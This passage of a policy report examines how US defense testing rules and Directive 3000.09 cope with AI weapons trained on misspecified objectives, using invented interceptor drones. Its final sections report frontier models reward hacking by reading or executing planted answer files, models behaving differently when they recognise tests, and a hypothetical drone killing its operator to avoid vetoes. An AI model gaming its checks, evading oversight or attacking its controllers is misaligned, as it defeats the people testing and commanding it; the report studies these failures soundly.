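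### Testing for behavior that nobody expected

Section 3 would apply to the base's drones even though the senior review would not. It covers all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under the directive and requires verification, validation and realistic testing, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior".

The directive does not define *emergent behavior*, but the term generally means behavior that nobody programmed and that arises from how a system's parts interact with each other or with their surroundings. Policy B is a borderline case, because its engineers did not expect the shootdowns but could have predicted them from the reward with a few lines of arithmetic. The phrase would give a tester enough authority to investigate.

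The provision specifically about AI is narrower. Under paragraph 3.a(2), testers "verify and validate" that the AI is robust according to its design requirements. Despite the word "validate", this test compares the AI with its requirements, which Policy B met. Paragraph 3.b adds a test of whether engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms "on new input data". Quick reprogramming is useful when an enemy changes tactics, but new data would not correct a wrong reward.

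After a system's initial operational testing, Section 3 requires further tests of any changes to make sure that "critical safety features" have not degraded. This check does not cover the ability to spare harmless aircraft if a fleet never learned it, because there is no such feature to degrade.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already included the two-stage senior review and defined failure in nearly the same way, but it did not mention AI. Several later changes affect how the directive would apply to a misspecified objective.

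| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Testable requirements | No official has the specific task of producing them | Separate paragraphs for non-AI elements and for the ethical principles |
| Limits on engagements that must match commanders' and operators' intentions | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Risk to non-targets in the senior review | No separate criterion | Paragraph 4.1.c(3), before development |
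| Emergent behavior that testers must analyze | Behavior caused by complex operational environments | Any unanticipated emergent behavior |
| Unintended engagement | Force that results in damage | Any use of force, with or without damage |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Waiver of the senior review | Does not extend to the legal review | Covers all the review requirements |

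Most of these changes make a wrong objective easier to catch. Unlike the 2012 definition, the 2023 definition of an unintended engagement would include an interceptor firing at a medical helicopter and missing, so investigators can learn from the near miss. The newer wording on emergent behavior also covers behavior that comes from training rather than from a complicated battlefield. Replacing "ensure" with "sufficient confidence" formally lowers the standard, but it more accurately reflects what testing can achieve.

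Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the revision did not radically alter the earlier policy and kept some of its significant loopholes. This judgment is fair about the waiver and the exclusions, but it undervalues the new criterion on non-targets.

The 2023 text also exempts more defensive weapons from paragraph 4.1.c(3). The exemption now covers networked defenses that are not at the site they protect, and weapons defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone.

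### The waiver and the exclusions

The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review under paragraph 4.2 in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. The 2012 text listed three officials, joined by the word "and", who could request a waiver, while the 2023 text lets any one of four do so. A waiver removes all of Section 4, including the criterion on non-targets, but leaves the testing duties in Section 3. The services must still conduct separate legal reviews under paragraph 2.9.c, which limits the effect of losing the exception for legal review. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

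Paragraph 1.1.b puts some systems outside the directive altogether. Most of the items are uncontroversial, such as unguided munitions and unexploded ordnance. Three of them leave out systems that could easily have a misspecified objective:

- **Cyber capabilities.** A program rewarded for disabling enemy computers might also disable a hospital's. An official told DefenseScoop (2023) that the exclusion dated from 2012 and that other policies covered cyber systems.
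- **Unarmed platforms.** A scouting drone rewarded for reporting as many targets as possible could report tractors as tanks. It has no weapon, but an artillery unit might act on its reports.
- **Systems that are not weapon systems.** Depending on how the Pentagon classifies it, this could include planning software that recommends targets to a human.

The last two kinds of system can contribute to an unintended engagement without being subject to the directive. If a person selects the target based on bad advice from software, the weapon may still work exactly as its operator intended.

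The directive does not cover early research either. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that it did not apply to science and technology work. That work includes laboratory projects, early prototypes and field experiments. Engineers may well choose a reward function at this stage and carry it into a later program, where it would already be an established part of the design when reviewers saw it.

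### How often has the Pentagon used the senior review?

There is no public evidence that the senior review has ever examined a weapon. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The outlet suggested that either no program had the features that trigger a review, or any that did had received a waiver. The defensive exemptions and the exclusion of early research make the first explanation quite plausible, since many advanced systems were still experimental.

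The Pentagon has since become less forthcoming. In January 2023 it told campaigners against autonomous weapons that it could not comment on specific systems. That October an official would not tell DefenseScoop whether any system had completed the review or was going through it (Vincent 2023), and gave no explicit reason. There may have been many reviews or none, so nobody outside the government can tell how strictly officials apply paragraph 4.1.c(3), or whether they have ever applied it.

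The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 should leave Congress better informed, because it requires annual reports to the defense committees through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The 2026 argument over definitions

The order to update the directive set off a debate about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Under the current text, that depends on who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and does not need senior review.

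Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) applies that distinction to a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks have scattered twenty minutes later and the swarm searches for them one by one, it is unclear whether the operator selected those targets. The article also suggests that a broad category such as "any armored vehicle" might be too vague to count as a specific group, but the glossary already states that a general class or a particular model of tank does not qualify. The glossary does not resolve the case of the scattered formation. This gap matters for misspecified objectives because the swarm needs a rule for recognizing members of the original formation, and a bad rule could lead it to other vehicles while it is still classified as semi-autonomous.

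Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a larger change in *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. They argue that the definition should include software that selects targets and commands weapons, as well as the munition that strikes. This would bring more objectives under the directive, including those of some planning systems that it might not cover now. They also call for systematic analysis after missions and for tools that let the people running a mission define "good" performance before deployment. Those tools would help only if "good" were defined correctly.

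The Pentagon's own account of the directive is confusing. In June 2026 an official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the directive "maintains" that a human operator has always been in the loop, but that phrase does not appear in the 2023 text. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had earlier pointed out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander could exercise by deciding when and where to launch drones.

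None of these proposals would settle whether Policy B is a failure. A revision could settle it by adding mistaken requirements and training objectives to the glossary's list of causes, and by defining failure as not performing as intended *or* not performing as designed. If paragraph 4.1.d repeated the criterion on non-targets, officials could also apply it to a trained system.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense authorization act that would put the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require systems to keep records of their target selection data and logic, and would create a repository of incidents covering system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Because "unintended behavior" is a separate category, the Pentagon could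 record the drones' shootdowns without first deciding whether a system that worked as designed had failed. The records of selection logic would help investigators trace the problem to the reward.

The Pentagon is reorganizing to field more of these weapons. It plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The 2023 definitions will govern the weapons the command receives unless they are revised first.

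## What do US military testing rules cover, and what do they leave out?

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons but leaves the detailed procedures to other documents. DoD Manual 5000.101 sets out the procedures for operational testing of AI, building on the rules for all systems in DoD Instruction 5000.98. Designated test agencies run the tests, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews selected programs and reports on them independently. The manual contains detailed instructions for testing whether a model performs as required, but no explicit instruction to check whether the requirement or the training objective was right.

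### Testing an AI system step by step

Testing starts with the data. The Department of Defense manual requires a plan that covers four datasets:

| Dataset | What it is for | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Developers |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting the settings that control training | Developers |
| Test | Assessing the trained model once learning is complete | Developers and testers, who share it |
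| Independent test | Assessing operational performance | Testers, who withhold it from developers |

The independent dataset is the main safeguard against developers tuning a model to the test data. It shares no examples with the other three datasets. It mixes inputs that resemble the training data with inputs that don't, and it allows for erroneous ones. For the interceptor drones, it might include a medical helicopter flying low and fast, which never appeared in training. But under the manual, testers also build this dataset from existing scenarios, such as those defense planners use. If the planners assumed no other aircraft would be present, the independent dataset may contain the same assumption as the requirement.

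Under the manual, testers may then examine the model on its own, but they must test it inside the complete system. Standalone tests can track safety, bias and instability during training, and show how deliberate attacks affect the model. Testers also have to allow for chance, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models. The developers may repeat the training until the model reaches its required performance figures.

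Next, testers assess the model together with the sensors, the other software and the crew. They check its behavior in operational test cases and work out the consequences of possible errors. They look for changes caused by compressing the model to fit the hardware it will run on. They also have to characterize any emergent behavior.

The test team must record any unexpected or emergent behavior, so a tester who watched Policy B shoot down four harmless aircraft would have to write it down. The stated purpose of these records is to inform future test planning. Under the Department of Defense instruction, planners must also allow time to correct deficiencies and check the corrections. But the testers do not decide whether to field the weapon. When the under secretary for acquisition is in charge of that decision, he or she is to "consider" the test reports.

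Monitoring continues after fielding. Program managers must set criteria for when a fielded system needs more testing, and test organizations must help detect *data drift*, a change in the inputs a model receives. Test organizations also support automated alerts and ways to disengage the system or return it to an earlier version. These measures are sensible for a system whose performance gets worse. But Policy B would shoot down harmless aircraft from its first day, without any drift, and an automated alert would catch this only if somebody had programmed the alert to treat those aircraft differently from attackers.

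### What accuracy, precision and recall measure

Under the Department of Defense manual, every test strategy includes measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Precision is the share of its positive answers that are correct, which for a drone means the share of the objects it shot that were real targets. Recall is the share of the real targets that the drone shot.

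Suppose the drones choose their targets with a classifier trained on labeled examples, which is the kind of AI the manual covers best. In the invented raid of ten attackers and four harmless aircraft, the classifier makes the same choices as either Policy A, which shot nine attackers and nothing else, or Policy B, which shot everything. The scores depend on what the people labeling the data counted as a target:

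| What counts as a target | Choices | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers only | Policy A | 93% | 100% | 90% |
| Attackers only | Policy B | 71% | 71% | 100% |
| Any object in the zone | Policy A | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Any object in the zone | Policy B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Policy B's flaw shows up in its precision score if the test data has the right labels, but with the wrong labels it scores perfectly on all three measures. Larger or more varied test data would not help if the same labeling rule applied to all of it.

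In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense advises testers to check whether the data labels cover every category that matters to the mission. It also cautions against relying on a single metric. A model that always predicts that no terrorist attack is imminent would be 99.99999 percent accurate but useless. The popular F1 score combines precision and recall but weights them equally, which decision makers rarely do. Testers should find out how much each matters to the system's users and check that the training reflects those priorities.

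### Which AI the manual excludes

Paragraph 1.1.b of the Department of Defense manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The department will update the manual when test procedures for them mature, but gives no date. Until then, the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the correct answer.

The practical reason is that the four datasets work well when every input has a known correct output. Reinforcement learning has no such answers, and the model usually generates its own training data in a simulator, so a tester can't simply set aside a tenth of the examples for later.

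However, the manual does not apply to the policy that picks the interceptor drones' targets, because that policy was trained by reinforcement learning. The fleet would still need operational testing under Instruction 5000.98 and would have to meet the testing requirements in Directive 3000.09. But the manual's AI-specific duties, including the independent dataset and the evaluation of the ethical principles, would not apply to the targeting policy. Developers state the objective most explicitly in reinforcement learning, where they write down a reward, so the manual excludes the cases in which a misspecified objective would be easiest to find by reading it.

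It is unclear how the exclusion applies to systems that combine types of AI. A drone might use a supervised classifier to recognize aircraft and a policy trained by reinforcement learning to choose which ones to attack. The exclusion applies to types of AI rather than whole systems, so the manual probably covers the classifier but not the policy. The manual is not entirely consistent, though, because it excludes generative AI but requires test plans to account for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful.

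The guidebooks fill only part of the gap. The Department of Defense discusses reinforcement learning in its February 2025 AI guidebook and promises to cover it more fully in a later release, along with guidance on generative AI. It says the testing of generative AI is in its infancy. Such testing is difficult partly because people use these models for tasks that nobody trained them to do. ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs, for example, somewhat surprised its developers. Testers therefore have to find out how well a model does its assigned task and which other tasks it can do reliably.

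The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems covers systems that act physically. It leaves out business systems and "human decision aids that do not physically act". An AI agent that drafts attack plans for a human staff could therefore fall outside the manual because it uses generative AI, and outside the autonomy guidebook because it does not act physically. The general instruction on operational testing would still apply if the Pentagon bought the agent through its normal acquisition system. New testing methods ordered in June 2026 may eventually provide more specific guidance.

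### The objective as a given

The Department of Defense manual defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The department took this wording almost exactly from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so it probably wasn't making a point about who should check a goal. But the manual's test procedures also treat the objectives as given. Testers compare the model's capabilities with operational and system requirements, and nothing in the manual explicitly directs them to ask whether those requirements, or the reward derived from them, describe what the commander wants.

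A determined tester could use the manual to justify looking beyond a system's written requirements. It requires test agencies to evaluate how often a system "performed unintended tasks". They must also study what the system, including its human operators, is supposed to do and what might prevent it from achieving its goals. Shooting down a harmless aircraft would ordinarily count as an unintended task, but it might not if the tester judges what was intended only by the written requirement.

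Testers can also influence the requirement before anyone builds the system. The Department of Defense instruction makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation an adviser to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a body of senior officers, to "inform and influence" requirements and concepts of operation. Each program's test team has a similar role, and test planning is supposed to begin alongside the acquisition strategy. The Director or a test team member could point out that the drones' requirement treats every aircraft as a target. But the instruction's stated aim for early planning is "measurable and testable" requirements, and the drones' requirement is already both.

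Testers need access to a training objective to check it. The Department of Defense manual requires program managers to give test organizations access to training data and the model's technical specifications. Test organizations also advise on contract terms for access to training methods. Neither provision names the reward function. A contractor could reasonably be expected to disclose it as part of the training method, but naming it in the contract would help avoid a dispute.

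### Ethics as a measure of effectiveness

As written, the manual makes the five ethical principles part of operational testing. Test agencies must take an evaluation of the principles into account when they judge whether a system is effective and suitable (3.3.a(1)). This goes beyond the documentation planners must provide in the test strategy (4.1.a(8)). An ethical weakness can therefore count against a system in the same report as poor accuracy or a confusing display.

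This gives the principles a firmer place than a separate ethics council could, because decision makers already have to consider operational test reports. But the Department of Defense refers testers to the Responsible AI Toolkit for the specifics, so the content of a compulsory evaluation depends on a voluntary toolkit. The manual also doesn't specify how much weight a principle should carry. If a tester concluded that a fleet was effective but poorly governable, the manual would provide no rule for combining the two findings.

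The manual's glossary also changes some of the principles:

- **Reliable** now includes consistent and accurate outputs, and the ability to withstand errors and recover quickly. This restores much of what critics had found missing from the 2020 text.
- **Equitable** now means that a system is fair and operates in an unbiased manner. The 2020 principle promised only deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
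- **Responsible** now covers "AI capabilities and DoD personnel" that exercise appropriate judgment. The 2020 principle applied only to people.

The new definition of "reliable" is useful to testers because they can measure consistency and recovery. It is less useful when the objective is misspecified, since Policy B is highly consistent. The change to "responsible" may just be careless drafting, but it is unfortunate because it blurs who has to answer for a machine's choices.

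### What the AI guidebook advises on rewards

The Pentagon's best guidance on misspecified objectives is in its AI guidebook, which is not binding. The Pentagon explains there that developers choose an *objective function*, a numerical measure of how well a model is doing, and that the learning algorithm has no other guidance about what makes an output good. It therefore says testers should know which function the developers chose and verify that it is "well aligned with actual operational goals". If the drones' testers followed this advice, they would probably find the mistake before the first flight.

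The guidebook illustrates the problem with a hypothetical detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contractor's payment depends on detecting a high share of attacks, training will heavily penalize missed attacks, so the detector will raise more false alarms. Soldiers may end up with a device they can't use on a real mission. Adding a penalty for false alarms helps only if its size reflects what commanders would accept. The Department of Defense advises testers to find out what the developers are maximizing and what the contractor is paid for, and to warn the program manager about any mismatch.

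It also describes detecting and diagnosing reward hacking in models trained by reinforcement as "a key DT&E function", meaning a job for developmental testers. Reward hacking is similar to what happens when an office rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work. The department wants testers to find out early how susceptible a design is, since a problem that appears late is expensive to fix.

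The advice on how to do this is less detailed. One suggested method for finding deficiencies is adversarial search, in which software uses the result of each test to choose the next one, gradually closing in on bad behavior. For the drones, it might vary an aircraft's height, speed and type until the fleet wrongly attacked it. This method requires a trustworthy simulator and, more importantly, a definition of "wrongly" that does not come from the reward.

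On that last point, the guidebook seems to contradict itself. In its section on measuring reinforcement learning, the Department of Defense calls the reward function the "natural metric" for a model's performance, reasoning that any better metric would also make a better reward. A tester who followed this advice would score Policy B at 12.2 and Policy A at 7.8, and could not detect reward hacking.

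The reasoning holds only when the better metric is practical to use in training. A base commander watching a recording of the raid could assess the drones far more accurately than the reward function does, but couldn't watch several million simulated raids. Live trials are also accurate but far too slow for training. Testers can rely on a few slow, accurate judgments while developers need millions of quick ones, so the two groups have good reason to use different measures. Elsewhere the guidebook recommends checking training measures against mission-level ones, which supports this view.

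The guidebook's suggested safety mechanism would not catch Policy B either. In *runtime assurance*, a monitor checks the learned model and switches to a simpler, more dependable one when the output appears unreliable. The Department of Defense suggests that the monitor check for unfamiliar situations, inputs or outputs, and for outputs that change sharply after tiny changes in the input. If harmless aircraft were common in training, shooting one down would involve a familiar situation, input and output.

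### Where the guidebook puts the check

The guidebook treats a mismatch between the reward and the mission as a model validation issue. Its list of things to evaluate during validation includes "alignment of the training reward function with mission priorities". A summary table lists machine learning problems alongside the approvals a program needs. The table places alignment of the objective function under model validation and accreditation (official acceptance of a model for a stated use). In the same row, the entry for responsible AI is "traceability", and the entries for safety and Directive 3000.09 are blank.

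An advisory Pentagon document assigns the task of catching a misspecified objective to model validation, not to the ethics review or the senior review of autonomous weapons. The blank entries in the table don't prohibit anyone else from checking the objective, and a good safety engineer might well do so. But a program office using the table as a checklist would not be prompted to discuss the reward with the officials who approve the weapon.

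This review barely existed when the guidebook came out. The Department of Defense's general policy on validating models and simulations leaves the details to its component organizations, such as the military services. According to the department, none of them had published procedures or standards for validating machine learning models as of February 2025. The authority to accredit a model also varies, and testers may not have it. A tester who discovered the drones' reward could call it a validation failure but not know who was supposed to act on the finding.

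Faulty cross-references in the guidebook are a smaller obstacle. One question in its table for testers is whether the reward function suits the intended mission. One of the sections cited for this question, 3.2.4.5, covers clustering, a technique for sorting data into groups. Reinforcement learning is in the next section. The table doesn't cite the section on reward hacking at all. A careful reader would still find both sections.

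The government may also have to pay for access to the reward. The Department of Defense notes that contractors may treat how they chose an objective as sensitive information, and that the government would have to negotiate for it. It suggests requesting bids with different levels of disclosure, so that a program can compare the price of the information with the testing it would save.

### Requirements in the autonomy guidebook

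The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems approaches the same problem through requirements, using the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers who know little about autonomy might require the arm to grasp the tool and not touch any objects, which is impossible because the tool is an object. They might then forbid contact only with objects on a list, which creates a loophole because no list can include everything that may enter the workspace. Or they might drop the detailed requirements as untestable, leaving the designer to guess what the arm should do.

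The drones' requirement has much the same fault as the list, because it leaves out some kinds of object found in the real sky. The department recognizes that a behavior can be desirable in some circumstances and undesirable in others, so a complete requirement has to describe the circumstances too. Concepts of operations also leave out a lot because human readers will fill it in. A pilot defending a base already knows not to shoot down an ambulance helicopter, but the drones need an explicit instruction.

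The guidebook also covers unintended behavior under "ethics challenges". The risks listed there include systems that cannot detect or avoid unintended consequences, or that people cannot switch off when they misbehave. The Department of Defense gives the example of a system that has already behaved in unintended ways but could save lives in an upcoming battle. A commander deciding whether to use it faces an ethical question, but why it misbehaved is an engineering question, and the answer may be a loophole of the kind described under requirements.

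The classification affects which tools a tester would reach for. The guidebook matches each challenge with recommended methods, and two useful ones appear on the list for ethics but not on the list for requirements:

- **Cognitive instrumentation** records what goes on inside a system's decision-making software. It could show that a drone identified an aircraft as harmless and attacked it anyway.
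- **Assurance cases** break a broad claim about a system into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. Reviewers also look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false.

An assurance case for the drones might claim that the fleet defends the base without endangering harmless aircraft. This would depend on a smaller claim that the reward reflects that aim, and anyone who looked at the reward would see that it does not. A team that thought it had only a requirements problem might never build the case. But a team could also build one and leave out the claim about the reward, since the general method does not specify which claims to make.

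The Department of Defense also recommends experiments that look for unknown behavior rather than confirm that a system meets its specification. Testers can set an open-ended goal, such as exploring how drones behave around mixed air traffic, and adjust the criteria as they learn. These experiments are one of the better ways to find a wrong objective, because they don't start from the specification that contains it. However, they need time, staff and realistic conditions, and they don't produce a simple pass or fail.

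### The CDAO's testing frameworks

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has published its own advice on testing AI, which the Department of Defense summarizes in the AI guidebook. The advice divides testing into four areas: the model, its integration with people, its integration with other equipment, and its performance under realistic mission conditions. The areas overlap, and the office wants some work in each to start earlier and continue later than it traditionally has.

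The advice most relevant to misaligned behavior concerns how AI systems integrate with people. If an AI system carries out actions, testers should assess whether those actions "match the operator's intent". This standard would catch Policy B, and unlike a comparison with requirements, it doesn't depend on the operator's intent having been written down accurately. The office also recommends free-play exercises, in which people and machines act without a script, followed by an investigation of any emergent behavior. It acknowledges that no ready-made measure of such behavior exists.

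The frameworks help testers less when they examine the equipment. The office considers a system functional if it does its intended work and meets its specified requirements, and does not separate the two. In its advice on mission testing, the office warns that a model trained on unrepresentative data may appear effective if the test data are unrealistic in the same way. This warning also applies to the drones. The Department of Defense instruction lets the office issue guidance and best practices on testing AI, but each service's test agency still has to find the money and people to follow them.

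### A smaller test office

In a memorandum of 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. He cited an internal review that found redundant and nonessential work that no law required, and argued that this work slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programs properly.

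After the cut, the test agencies still carry out most operational tests, so the drones would still fly against targets on a range. But fewer people in Washington can independently review a test plan, question a requirement before the joint council, or notice that a range has no harmless aircraft on it. The same office wrote the Department of Defense manual, which leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI. Extending the manual to cover them now falls to a staff about half as large as when it was written.

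## How can a system pass its tests and still pursue the wrong objective?

The worse of the two interceptor policies scores higher on a test range where only attackers fly. Suppose ten attackers enter the zone. Policy A, which spared every harmless aircraft in the earlier raid, destroys nine attackers with 12 interceptors and scores 9 − (0.1 × 12) = 7.8. Policy B, which shoots at anything in the zone, destroys all ten with 13 interceptors and scores 10 − (0.1 × 13) = 8.7.

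Both policies meet the written requirement, but B uses slightly fewer interceptors per object (1.30, compared with 1.33 for A). A tester who saw only these results would have good reason to recommend B.

Correcting the reward would not change the ranking on this range. If the score counted only attackers and subtracted 10 points for each harmless aircraft destroyed, B would still win, because the range has no harmless aircraft.

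| What flies on the range | How testers score the raid | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attackers | Original reward | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Ten attackers | Corrected reward | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Ten attackers, four harmless aircraft | Original reward | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| Ten attackers, four harmless aircraft | Corrected reward | 7.8 | −31.8 |

Policy A scores higher only in the last row, where the score penalizes the mistake and the range includes situations in which a policy can make it. A program could easily get both the score and the range wrong, since a planner who doesn't expect harmless aircraft will probably leave them out of the requirement, the reward and the range plan. One precaution is to have someone else choose the test traffic, perhaps from records of what flies near the base.

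### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the testers do add harmless aircraft, and a new version of the fleet spares all of them. How much this proves depends on the number of trials. If the chance of a wrongful shootdown in each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run that long would happen only 5 percent of the time:

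(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly *p* = 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 10 percent, and 300 with a rate as high as about 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials if the fleet fails once.

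Few programs could afford 3,000 live raids. Simulated raids are much cheaper, but they only bound the failure rate in the simulator, which may be built on the designers' assumptions. Retraining the drones also produces a new control policy, so strictly speaking the count of test raids starts again.

The trials must also come from the conditions of real use. If a harmless aircraft crosses the zone in one raid out of 50 and the fleet always shoots it down, the failure rate is 2 percent per raid. A test of 30 randomly chosen raids would still have a 55 percent chance (0.98³⁰) of including no harmless aircraft. The testers would need about 150 raids for a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem at least once.

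Random sampling is a poor way to find this kind of fault. A jammed data link may cause trouble only occasionally, but Policy B fires at every harmless aircraft it meets, so a single well-chosen trial exposes it. The difficulty is choosing that trial. If the drones had learned to attack anything low and fast, no number of tests with airliners at high altitude would reveal the fault. An enemy can also look for untested conditions, so those won't occur at a fixed rate.

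### Behavior that changes under test

A system may also behave differently on the range than at the base, even without anything resembling awareness. For safety, range staff might have the harmless aircraft fly fixed oval circuits, and drones trained on those circuits could learn to spare anything that flies in ovals. They would pass every trial and then attack a harmless helicopter flying in a straight line.

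A language model could also learn to behave differently when it recognizes a test, even if nobody intended it to. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. Language models process descriptions of their situation and can produce text about whether it is a test. Researchers look for such statements in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

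*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of test awareness that bias results in opposite directions. A model with *simulation awareness* reasons as if its surroundings are unreal and may take harmful actions that it would avoid in real use, so tests make it look worse than it is. A model with *evaluation awareness* recognizes that its conduct is being tested and may behave better than usual, which makes it look safer than it is. The rule of three can't correct for either bias, since 3,000 trials that a model recognizes as tests provide little information about how it behaves the rest of the time.

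### DARPA's dogfights

The clearest military example is the AlphaDogfight Trials, held in August 2020 by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters in gun battles. The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 in the simulator. It reportedly favored head-on gun attacks, which the training rules for human pilots forbid because of the risk of collision.

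Whether the agent's objective was misspecified depends on what DARPA wanted. The goal of the contest was to win simulated fights in which nobody could get hurt, and head-on attacks were a good way to do that. If the same agent flew a real jet with people in both aircraft, its objective would leave out an important consideration, the danger to those people. An agent can therefore legitimately pass a test for one use and still have the wrong objective for the next, with no change to its software.

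DARPA and the Air Force had to deal with this problem before AI agents could fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots. Agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one of them fought a practice dogfight against a crewed F-16. The team treated the training rules as constraints and checked whether the agents followed them. DARPA says the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights.

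This was a sensible fix. A minimum separation between aircraft works well as a constraint because instruments can measure it and pilots had already settled on the figure. A rule to spare harmless aircraft is harder to check because something first has to identify the aircraft as harmless.

The flights don't establish a low failure rate, though. DARPA counted 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Even if none of them had involved a violation, that would only put the failure rate below about 13 percent. That estimate also assumes the software stayed the same, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the period.

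### The "rogue drone" of 2023

A much better-known story is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI test and operations for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator vetoed a strike, the drone killed the operator. After trainers penalized that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment.

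The drone story is reasonable as a thought experiment. If only a veto lowers the drone's score, preventing the veto raises the score, and penalizing one way of preventing it leaves others open. But the story also assumes a simulator in which the drone can attack its own side, and enough training for it to discover that doing so raises its score. Like the invented interceptors, the story can illustrate how a bad reward works, but it isn't evidence of how often one leads to a disaster.

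### Reward hacking in frontier models

There is far more published evidence on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, because researchers outside the military can test them. Much of this evidence concerns software tasks, where a model scores points if its program passes a set of checks.

In June 2025, Sydney Von Arx, Lawrence Chan and Elizabeth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model reward hacked in about 30 percent of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1 percent on a broader set of software tasks. The model could generally see how the research tasks were scored. This is a reason for defense programs to keep the details of a test from the system as well as from its developers.

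Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured the behavior without relying on anyone's judgment of a model's motives. In each of 89 computing tasks, they placed a folder containing the answers and the tests where the model could reach it, and software monitors recorded whenever the model opened those files. They ran five models on every task, once with no warning and once with each of four increasingly specific warnings, collecting 2,225 records.

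| Model | No warning | General warning against hacks | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read that folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The figures from runs without a warning may overstate the problem. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not explicitly forbid opening them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 reported at the end that it had read the answer and offered to redo the task without it. The figures are too low in another respect, because the monitors could detect only the shortcuts that the researchers had planted.

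Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, since designers can ask a model not to cheat but usually don't know which loopholes exist. With that warning, models still used the planted files in 12 to 60 percent of runs. The specific bans worked much better, but they could have loopholes too. One run is a small example of a misspecified requirement. GLM-5.2 followed the ban's wording by executing the forbidden files instead of reading them, and it wrote in its reasoning that the instruction prohibited only reading.

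The same researchers tried four of the models on two tests from 2025. In ImpossibleBench, by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, the checks contradict the written specification, so a program can pass only by breaking the specification. The models passed this way on 78 to 100 percent of tasks. In EvilGenie, by Jonathan Gabor, Jayson Lynch and Jonathan Rosenfeld, the hacking rate was at most 2 percent. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on the planted-folder test and least often on ImpossibleBench. A low score on one test of reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that a model will score low on another, and a program office should be wary of any supplier that offers a single figure.

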